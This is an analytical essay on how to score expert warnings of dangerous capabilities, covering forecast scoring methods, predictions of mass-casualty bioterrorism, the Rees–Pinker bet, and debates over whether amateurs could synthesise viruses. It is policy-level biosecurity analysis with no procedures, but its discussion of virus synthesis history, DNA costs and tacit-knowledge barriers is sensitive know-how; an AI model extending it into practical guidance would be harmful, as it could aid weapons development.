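# How reliable are expert claims that a dangerous capability is a few years away?

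## What a "few years away" claim says and how to score it

Experts in biotechnology, computer security and artificial intelligence have often told governments that a dangerous capability is a few years away. A dangerous capability is the ability of a person, group, state or machine to cause large-scale harm by a particular technical means, such as releasing an engineered virus or breaking the encryption that protects bank transfers. The accuracy of these claims matters because governments spend money and restrict research based on them long before anyone can check them.

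Quantum computing is a current example. A quantum computer exploits quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders meant in part to protect existing infrastructure from such a machine (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). Three days later, *OMB issues instructions agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the White House budget office had ordered federal agencies to change their encryption in phases and submit a plan for doing so. The agencies have until 2031, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes official advice on which systems to move first. Nobody knows when the machine will arrive, so the deadline could turn out to be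 too late (if it arrives in 2029) or lead agencies to spend extra on speed they didn't need (if it arrives in 2060).

Warnings can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen within the predicted time, while a miss is an event that happens sooner than forecast or that nobody forecast.

### Four stages

Suppose an expert warns, "Within five years, criminal gangs will be able to black out a major city by hacking its power grid." In year three, a university team blacks out a simulated city on a test network, and newspapers report that the warning has come true. In year four, a gang attacks a real grid and cuts power to one suburb for forty minutes. At the end of year five, police seize the most skilled gangs' tools and find that none of these gangs could have blacked out a city.

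Whether the warning came true depends on the stage:

| Stage | What has to happen | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Someone shows that it can be done | Yes, in year three |
| Access | The feared actors can do it | No |
| Use | Someone tries it | Yes, in year four |
| Harm | Damage occurs on the scale warned of | No |

The stages usually come in this order, though people sometimes attempt things they cannot do, as the gang did here. Years can pass between stages, and some capabilities never get past the first.

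The words "will be able to" make this a warning about access, the hardest stage to check. Researchers tend to publish demonstrations, and news outlets report blackouts, but a gang that has a capability and doesn't use it leaves little trace. A critic of the warning will probably cite the absence of blackouts, and a defender the university's experiment, but neither shows whether the gangs had the ability.

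### Turning a warning into a forecast

Terms such as "a few years" and "a major city" can be read in different ways, so before anyone can score a warning, someone has to write down its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether it came true. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for an AI system that vets forecasting questions. The basic test is whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. The checklist also covers details that cause disputes later, such as whether a cutoff of 50% means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".

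The grid warning might be specific enough to score if it read, "By 31 December 2031, a criminal group without state backing will cut power to at least one million people for at least 24 hours through a remote computer attack, according to the national energy regulator." This wording makes it a forecast about harm. A forecast about access would need different wording and a different source, perhaps a published police finding that a group had working tools.

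Real warnings are seldom easy to score. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The deadline is clear and "unlikely" has an official meaning, but "more advanced uses" is much vaguer. The analysts also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI with a transformative effect on society, so a breakthrough would make the forecast void rather than wrong.

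Secret forecasts written for governments can also be too vague to score. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) reviewed about six years of reports from one intelligence unit. About 20% of the forecasts with a numerical probability defined the event too loosely to judge clearly whether it had happened. Roughly 16% of forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number.

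### What the probability words mean

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the classic case of a misunderstood phrase. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department reader took the phrase to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

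Kent drew up a table that matched words to odds, but it met a lot of resistance from colleagues. Intelligence agencies now have official versions. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) rules for US analysts, and the British one comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

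| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
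| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these ranges would surprise an ordinary reader. An American analyst can call an attack "unlikely" while giving it a 44% chance. A British "realistic possibility" means close to a 50% chance. Other bodies use different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives "likely" as 60–90% at NATO and 66–100% at the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

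Publishing a scale that defines probability words does little by itself to help readers interpret them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a pop-up, helped much less.

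Confidence is separate from probability. In the British system, a confidence rating describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, so an analyst can have high confidence in a judgement that an attack is unlikely. The American rules forbid analysts to state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

### Calibration, the Brier score and base rates

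A forecast can be scored once it has a probability and we know whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If one expert gives the grid attack a 60% chance, another gives it 10%, and the attack does not happen, the first scores 0.6² = 0.36 and the second scores 0.1² = 0.01. If the attack does happen, they score 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

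Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, and wanted one that gave forecasters no reason to shade their real opinion. Squaring does this. A forecaster who truly believes in a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 30%, 0.25 by stating 50%, and 0.30 by stating zero. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are double the modern ones.)

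The absence of an attack is some evidence that the expert who said 10% was the better forecaster, but one event cannot prove it. That outcome was 90% likely if the 10% forecast was right and 40% likely if the 60% forecast was right, so it favours the 10% forecast by a little over two to one. A single attack would have favoured the 60% forecast by six to one.

Judging a forecaster well takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Even ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration well, because a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten unrelated events a 60% chance each will see four or fewer of them happen about one time in six.

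*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses over 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO members and partner countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. When half of a group judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110%. The judgements were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, so they reflect intuition more than considered analysis.

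Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 written forecasts and got very different results. The average score was 0.074, and the analysts were, if anything, too cautious. But those forecasts were about political and military events a year or so ahead at most, so neither result transfers easily to an expert's prediction that a new technology will arrive in several years.

A Brier score also needs a comparison, and the natural one is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If an event happens once in a hundred years, a person who says "1%" every year will average about 0.01 without knowing anything but the history. In the intelligence data, forecasting the overall frequency of events for every question would have scored 0.240. The analysts reduced that by 0.182 by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, but imperfect calibration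 added 0.016, which gives their score of 0.074.

Experts do not always beat the base rate, even when forecasting their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared researchers' predictions about medical trials they ran with the results. On average, the researchers gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, but 13% did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, compared with 0.14 for quoting the base rate.

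The hard part of estimating a base rate for a dangerous capability is choosing which past events to count. A forecaster could count successful attacks, failed attempts or earlier expert warnings about similar technologies, and each would give a different rate. If something has never happened, counting successes gives a rate of zero, even though the actual chance may be higher.

### From five years to one

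A forecast over several years implies a probability for each year. Suppose an expert gives a capability an even chance of arriving within five years, and the yearly chance, h, stays the same. The probability that it does not arrive in those five years is (1 − h)⁵, which must equal one half, so h is about 13%. Dividing 50% by five gives 10%, which is too low, because a 10% chance each year gives only a 41% chance over five years. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* uses the same arithmetic to warn homeowners that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of striking at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

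The yearly figure lets us count quiet years, in which the capability does not appear, as evidence against a forecast. At 13% a year, the chance of seeing nothing is 50% over five years, 25% over ten and 12.5% over fifteen. If a sceptic puts the yearly chance at 2% and we start by giving the two views equal weight, the weight on the expert's view should fall to about 36% after five quiet years, 23% after ten and 14% after fifteen. An expert who keeps repeating "an even chance in the next five years" therefore loses credibility steadily, though no single year refutes the claim.

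The expert can fairly reply that the chance of arrival rises as technology improves. Yearly chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 18% and 27% also give about an even chance over five years. On that path, three years without the capability would be unsurprising, and the chance of arrival in the remaining two would still be 40%, compared with 24% if the yearly chance were constant. This is a good defence only if the expert described the rising path at the start, rather than offering it as an excuse after those three years.

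### Three traps, and a rule

Some problems remain even when the arithmetic is careful. A warning may lead people to prevent the event it describes, which makes it look like a false alarm. The warnings people remember are an unrepresentative sample, because dramatic failures and lucky hits are more memorable than dull, accurate forecasts. And no outcome can count against a vague claim, such as an expert's statement that gangs "could" attack the grid "in the coming years".

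The wording and date of a claim have to come from the original warning, not from later retellings by supporters or critics. A claim that includes a probability can be given a Brier score. Without one, a scorer can say at most whether the event happened in time, and sometimes the claim is too vague to score at all. In every case, the scorer should record who said what would happen, by when and at which stage, and then check what happened.

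## Predictions of a mass-casualty biological attack by 2013 and 2020

In the 2000s, a US senator's survey of experts, a commission created by Congress and a British astronomer all made forecasts of a biological attack or accident with many victims by dates that have now passed. The survey is easy to score, the commission's forecast takes some interpretation, and whether the astronomer was right depends on the origin of COVID-19.

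### What the forecasters had to go on

*World at Risk* (2008) gives a good summary of the evidence at the time. It is the report of a commission, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, that Congress had set up to study the threat from weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly built a biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 scientists and technicians. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many people with rare and dangerous skills were left looking for work.

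Terrorists and lone attackers had achieved far less:

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon | 751 people ill with food poisoning, no deaths |
| 1993 | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult | Released a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo |
| 1999–2001 | Al-Qaeda | Tried to develop an anthrax weapon, with no known success |
| 2001 | Sender of anthrax letters in the United States | 22 people infected, 5 of whom died |

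Aum failed despite having money and trained scientists. The 2001 letters killed five people with about 15 grams of material, but the Justice Department identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades in the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him. The commissioners concluded that the country should worry more about trained biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology.

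Several biological attacks had occurred in 25 years, but none had killed more than a handful of people.

### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had spent years on programmes to secure Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. They included former defence secretaries, diplomats and arms inspectors. He asked them for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" in the next five years and in the next ten (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

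The average estimate was 19.7% over five years and 32.6% over ten. The medians were lower, at 10% and 20%, because some respondents gave very high figures. On the ten-year question, three experts put the risk below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

No such attack happened by 2010 or by 2015, even on a loose reading, since no biological attack in those years caused anything like "numerous fatalities". Treated as a single forecast, the ten-year average has a Brier score of 0.326² = 0.11, and the median has a score of 0.04. Both are respectable, but an expert who answered 97% scored 0.94.

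The lack of a biological attack does not refute the average answer, because if the chance of one was about 20%, there would be none four times out of five. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about weapons policy, however, suggested that 2010 would have to be a very bad year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

Lugar's combined forecast scored worse. His experts also estimated the risks of nuclear, chemical and radiological ("dirty bomb") attacks, and he put the chance of at least one of the four kinds at "as much as 70%" over ten years. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of these attacks had occurred since the survey, and they could not work out how Lugar had got 70% from the answers. A 70% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as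 the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor. That seems too harsh on the average five-year answer, because they judge the forecasts partly by how close they came to zero, and nobody could have known that zero was the right answer. Their other findings are more damaging. They estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast explained only 8% of the variation, much of the rest of which probably came from differences between the experts. The answers also bunched around the middle, with 12% between 50% and 59% and about 4% in each neighbouring band, perhaps because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know.

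Lugar had warned readers that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He had chosen people whose opinions he respected, and he wanted to draw more attention to the subject. Even so, of 119 later documents that cited the survey, Booker and colleagues classed only 14 as critical. The other 105 used or endorsed its results, although 15 of those expressed some doubts.

### "More likely than not" by the end of 2013

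The Graham-Talent commission went further than Lugar's experts. Its nine members spent six months on the question and, with their staff, interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. In December 2008 they announced that it was "more likely than not" that terrorists somewhere in the world would use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". They thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the prediction drew more attention and criticism than the recommendations did.

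The commission was not a fully independent check on the survey. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who had written a book on nuclear terrorism, answered Lugar's questions and then sat on the commission.

The forecast is also somewhat inconsistent with the commissioners' own account of the threat. They accepted the view of officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, though they thought a group could learn quickly by recruiting skilled scientists. For such an attack to happen by 2013, a group had to gain the capability and then use it. Even if each step had a 70% chance, the chance of both would be only 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The risk of a nuclear attack would raise the total somewhat, but the commissioners considered that kind of attack harder to carry out.

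The "unless" clause makes the forecast hard to score, because a defender could say that the world did act. But a year later, in a January 2010 report card on the government's progress, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast, called it unanimous, and gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. That grade makes it hard to argue that the warning had worked by then.

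### Do the 2013 ricin letters count?

In April 2013 a Mississippi man mailed letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Obama, a senator and a local judge. The next month a Texas woman sent ricin letters to Obama and the mayor of New York. Nobody died in either case.

They arguably count, because the forecast set no minimum number of deaths and the commissioners defined biological weapons to include toxins, giving ricin as an example. US criminal law also treats any weapon involving a toxin, however small, as a weapon of mass destruction.

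The case against counting the ricin letters as the predicted attack is stronger. The commissioners said they had picked nuclear and biological weapons for their potential to "kill in the most massive numbers". They also said that most toxins cannot cause large numbers of casualties without processing and a delivery system, and compared the raw material to a bullet without a rifle. Both senders were trying to frame someone else, so "terrorist attack" is a doubtful description. And ricin had already turned up in the US mail in 2003 and in a Senate office in 2004, so another letter was easy to predict without a commission.

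On a strict reading, then, the forecast was a false alarm. The commissioners gave no exact probability, but anything above 50% scores worse than 0.25, and 60% would score 0.36. If the letters count, 60% scores 0.16. (A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, but sarin is a chemical weapon, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army.)

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, beginning by the end of 2020 at the latest. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, bet $400 against the prediction, with the winnings going to charity. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two wrote together, Rees says he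 fervently hoped to lose.

Rees argued that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulation would work about as well as the drug laws do. He based his forecast of harm on this forecast of access. Pinker answered that the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened before. He also thought that people take pessimists too seriously.

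The terms, which Ostertag quotes in *All We Have Is Each Other*, specified how to count victims. The total would come from whichever of three health authorities had the highest number, and would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but exclude indirect deaths. The two men had no rule for deciding what caused the event, and their dispute turned out to be entirely about the cause.

COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties in six months. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but wrong if it came naturally from an animal, because he had excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, he and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence.

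They later borrowed a rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website. According to Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. By early December 2024, none had said so. Ridley, a friend of both men who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, thought bureaucratic inertia would decide the bet, and he has a point. Most of the agencies had expressed no view, so the outcome depended more on their willingness to speak than on the evidence.

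Pinker put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6 while expecting to win the bet. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

The origin of the COVID-19 virus is still unresolved. WHO (2025) published its expert group's findings in June 2025, and its director-general said that all hypotheses remained open. In a 2026 article excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that no one can be certain without more data. The fair score for Rees's prediction is therefore "unknown", even though one side won the wager on its agreed terms.

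A laboratory origin would support only part of his reasoning. He was worried about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses, and an accident at a government research institute would be a different kind of failure. Such an accident would not support the Lugar or Graham-Talent forecasts, which both concerned terrorism.

### The sceptic and the later survey

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued against such warnings in a 2005 study for the US Army War College. He complained that the US government had committed almost $30 billion in about four years with hardly any analysis of what terrorists could do. Official estimates of the number of countries with offensive biological programmes had fallen by a quarter to a third from their peak of 13 in 2001. The two most serious terrorist efforts, by Aum and al-Qaeda, had failed.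 He also feared that the response was making matters worse by spreading dangerous knowledge to more laboratories.

Leitenberg gave no probability, so he has no Brier score to compare with the others. But he looked at the same cases as the commissioners, gave more weight to the failures, and reached a conclusion closer to what happened.

Experts were no closer to agreement ten years later. In 2015 Crystal Boddie and colleagues published a survey in *Science* that asked specialists to estimate the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. Their answers averaged 57.5% but ranged from near zero to certainty, so a government could have found an expert to support almost any policy. No such attack had occurred by 2025, which gives the average a Brier score of 0.33.

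### Eighteen quiet years

The forecasts cover different periods, so converting each one to a yearly chance makes them easier to compare. The last column below shows the probability of no attack in the 18 years since the end of 2008 if that yearly chance had stayed constant.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Yearly chance | Chance of 18 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, median | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% | 67% |
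| Lugar survey, average | 32.6% in 10 years | 3.9% | 49% |
| Boddie survey, average | 57.5% in 10 years | 8.2% | 21% |
| Graham-Talent, lowest reading | 50% in 5 years | 13% | 8% |

The absence of a mass-casualty biological attack is rather surprising if the commission was right, but not if the median expert in Lugar's survey was. Someone who initially thought the commission's figure of 13% a year and a sceptic's 2% were equally likely to be right would now give the commission's figure about an 11% chance.

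The commissioners said the risk was growing, which might explain a few early years without an attack but makes the later ones harder to explain. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack rose from 2% to 27% over the first five years, which also gives about an even chance of one by the end of 2013, and then stayed at 27%. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an attack would be under 1%.

### Why the attacks did not come

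Defenders of the warnings point to prevention and luck. Prevention has stopped some people. The US invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's anthrax work in 2001, and in 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin for a planned attack. But the invasion came before all three forecasts of the 2000s, so the forecasters already knew about it. The commissioners also complained that US policy on bioterrorism put too little emphasis on prevention. Stockpiled vaccines and drugs mostly reduce deaths after an attack. The forecasts covered the whole world, and American stockpiles do little for people in Lagos or Jakarta. If preparedness were the main explanation, we would expect to see more cases in which a serious attack failed or killed fewer people than intended.

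Luck is a reasonable defence of a 3.9% yearly chance. It is a poor defence of 13%.

A better explanation is that making a biological weapon that can kill large numbers of people is difficult, as the commissioners themselves said. Part of the difficulty is that it takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Another explanation is that governments, and terrorists with specific aims, have reason to avoid a weapon whose spread they can't predict. Rees and Pinker agree on this, though it applies less to anthrax, which does not pass from person to person. Guns, bombs and vehicles are also much easier to use.

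That leaves people who want mass death for its own sake. Pinker argues that there are very few of them, fewer still have the necessary skill and discipline, and complicated plots tend to collapse through accidents, incompetence, defections or surveillance. Rees replies that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world. He is right about the stakes, which would justify precautions even at a yearly chance of 1%, but they are not evidence of when an attack will happen.

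## Warnings that amateurs would soon make viruses

In the years of the attack forecasts, some writers also warned that hobbyists would soon be making viruses at home. Companies had begun to make DNA to order, and prices were falling.

These warnings often mixed two claims. The first, that trained specialists would soon be able to build almost any known virus from its published genetic sequence, has largely come true. The second was that people without training would be able to do the same, but no amateur is publicly known to have done it.

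### From poliovirus to horsepox

In the early 1970s Har Gobind Khorana and 17 colleagues spent years making one small gene, 207 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) long. *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007) describes how much faster the work became. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York made an infectious poliovirus, about 7,400 letters long, from published sequence data and mail-order materials, which took about a year. In 2003 a group at the Venter Institute made a somewhat smaller virus, which infects bacteria, in two weeks. In 2005 researchers rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which had died out in nature.

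In 2017 news came out that David Evans's team at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature. The horsepox genome is nearly 30 times as long as poliovirus's.

After the polio work, Wimmer warned that "the world had better be prepared," as quoted in *Risk Assessment of Synthetic Genomics* (2007). But he also said that "an evildoer would not use that very tedious method" when dangerous viruses already exist in nature. Collett (2007) quotes that second remark in *Impact of Synthetic Genomics on the Threat of Bioterrorism with Viral Agents* and adds that the method was quickly becoming less tedious.

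All these teams were specialists, so their successes are only indirect evidence about amateurs.

### The price of DNA

Much of the argument that amateurs would soon make viruses rested on charts. In 2003 Rob Carlson, a biotechnology researcher, compared progress in reading and writing DNA with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Journalists named the charts "Carlson curves". They seemed to show that people would soon be able to use the technology at home. Garfinkel and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the cost of synthetic genes had fallen 50-fold in 15 years, halving every 32 months.

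In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, Carlson (2005) wrote that he had not meant his charts as a quantitative prediction and was not proposing a Moore's Law for biology. But he guessed that the charts gave a lower bound on future progress, because biology is much cheaper than chip-making.

That guess was too optimistic for DNA synthesis. A price that halves every 32 months falls by about 23% a year. By about 2016, according to Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors*, gene prices were falling by only about 5% a year, so they would take more than 13 years to halve. He had earlier blamed weak competition and chemistry several decades old. Around 2013, the head of one start-up had suggested that costs would immediately fall 100,000-fold.

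Reading DNA became much cheaper in those years, so anyone who cited "the falling cost of DNA" without saying whether they meant reading or writing it could mislead people about how easy it was becoming to make a virus.

The price charts measured only the cost of DNA. Even if DNA were free, an amateur would still need the skill to make a virus from it. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control expert, made this point in 2011 in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* He quoted a US government advisory board, which had concluded that DNA synthesis was readily accessible but that turning the DNA into a working virus was "somewhat of an art".

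### Scoring the two forecasts

Garfinkel and colleagues made the most careful dated forecast in a 20-month study that included three workshops and commissioned background papers, one of them Collett's. They expected that making an infectious virus would remain harder for five years than getting one from nature or a laboratory, with a few important exceptions. They said that in ten years it "may" be easier to make almost any disease-causing virus than to get it from those sources.

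The difficulty ratings were for someone with an equipped laboratory and experience in virology and molecular biology. Tucker pointed out that they did not imply that people with only basic training would be among the first to succeed.

That condition was easy to overlook. In *Living Legos*, a 2008 editorial in Issues in Science and Technology, Kevin Finneran quoted the forecast accurately, but he also imagined a day "when amateurs could assemble genes in their garages" and invited readers to think about terrorists with the same ability. Tucker (2008) thought it reasonable to worry about malicious "biohackers", since there were already thousands of malicious computer hackers, but by 2011 he was calling such scenarios "probably exaggerated".

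Few people said when amateurs would be able to make viruses. An exception was *The Atlantic*, which imagined anonymous biohackers designing a virus in 2016 to kill the US president.

| Forecast | Who would do it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a virus stays harder than obtaining one, with exceptions (Garfinkel and colleagues) | Trained people with a laboratory | 2012 | Probably right |
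| Making almost any virus "may" be easier than obtaining it (Garfinkel and colleagues) | Trained people with a laboratory | 2017 | Right about growing ability, unproven on the comparison |
| Biohackers design a virus to kill the president (*The Atlantic*) | Anonymous biohackers | 2016 | Did not happen |

The ten-year forecast deserves some credit. Researchers synthesized horsepox on schedule, and synthesis may be the only way to obtain an extinct virus. But nobody has shown that making a virus is now easier than finding one in "almost any" case, and the forecast said "may", so it could hardly have been wrong. The *Atlantic* scenario was a false alarm if we read it as a forecast, though a magazine's imagined future is easy to criticize.

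Carlson himself gave a much later date for amateurs. In *Biological technology in 2050*, garage biology is "well underway" by the middle of the century. Hobbyists had laboratories decades before that, but used them for much simpler things than making viruses.

A newer forecast is still open. Five US Army officers at the Army War College judged it 71–85% likely that easier access to biotechnology would lead a non-state group to produce "a biological threat" to the United States by 2035 (Mitchell, Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Biothreat Assessment 2035*). They said they were not experts in the subject. The forecast has a date and a probability, but "a biological threat" is so broad a term that one of their illustrations is a home-grown bacterium that leaks from a garage and kills hundreds of pets.

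### What the hobbyists were doing

Do-it-yourself biology took off after 2008, when enthusiasts began to pool their money for shared "community labs". *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports the first survey of the movement, which received 359 responses. Most respondents were learning the basics. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria, and only 13% had synthesised a gene, which is far simpler than making a virus. Respondents most often described their projects as educational or personal exploration.

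Nearly all the amateurs surveyed worked with organisms that do not cause disease. Of the 210 who answered a question about this, 12 had done work that called for stricter precautions, mostly with human cells. Only 8% worked solely at home. The rest shared space with other people, who would probably have noticed anything alarming.

The members were also less amateur than the name suggests. About 19% had a doctorate, and 28% also worked in a university, company or government laboratory. This may be partly why people confused the two forecasts, since a "biohacker" could be a teenager with a kit or a molecular biologist working in their spare time.

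The survey is limited as evidence about danger because people chose whether to answer, and anyone planning an attack would presumably have ignored it. It is also 13 years old, and Grushkin and colleagues thought members would almost certainly become more skilled.

Hobbyists are also an imperfect test of the forecast, which was about whether amateurs would be able to make a virus. Hardly any of these hobbyists were trying to, so the absence of homemade viruses could reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of skill.

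### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between specialists and amateurs is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that a published procedure can't convey, such as a feel for when an experiment is going wrong. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how biologists work, found that the poliovirus team had relied heavily on skills built up over years. One step depended on subtle tricks and sensory cues, and other people could not reproduce the result without them (as described by Tucker).

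The best evidence from weapons programmes comes from the Soviet Union. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon handed production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant had detailed instructions, samples and a superpower's backing, but still took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of testing. A plant given the Soviet smallpox weapon to produce also needed help on site from the weapon's designers.

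Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that part of this knowledge belongs to teams and is lost when they break up, so no single person could have all of it. The precautions a secret group takes to stay hidden also make it harder for its members to learn from each other.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough, even for professionals. It is weaker evidence about a lone amateur's chances of making a virus, because the staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to manufacture a finished weapon, and making a virus is only one part of that. The warnings were often vague about whether amateurs would soon be able to make a virus or a finished weapon.

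The main objection is that once-rare skills become common. Tucker calls this "de-skilling" and cites standard genetic engineering techniques that advanced high school students can now use. Gerald Epstein, who co-wrote the 2007 study, thought the same was happening to virus synthesis. But *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) treats de-skilling as one of the field's "myths".

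History partly supports both sides. The high school students are real, but similar predictions have failed before. Tucker cites research by the historian Helen Anne Curry on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when promoters promised that amateur gardeners would soon use X-rays and chemicals to create new varieties. The techniques did produce new roses and orchids, but amateur gardeners never adopted them as predicted.

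Another objection is that a group without the skills could hire people who have them. Kuhn (2007), in *Defining the terrorist risk*, accepted that tacit knowledge was important and often overlooked, but thought it would matter less for terrorists who could pay trained scientists. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that even a team of excellent recruits would have to make the technology work in a new place. That seems right, though it suggests delay and frequent failure rather than impossibility. According to NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*, Vogel thinks that synthetic biology is not ripe for terrorists to exploit, but that there are significant gaps in what we know about the practical work.

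### "The myth of the tacit knowledge barrier"

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued that people take too much comfort from all this (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*). They have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They mainly object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

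They agree that a lack of expert judgement holds novices back, but say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

Dividing tacit knowledge into separate skills is an improvement on treating it as a single barrier, but the figures show only that basic laboratory work is widespread, which few of the sceptics would deny. The disagreement is about whether basic work is enough to make a virus. Jia and colleagues have good reason not to publish a detailed case that it is, but without one, outsiders cannot check the most important step in the argument.

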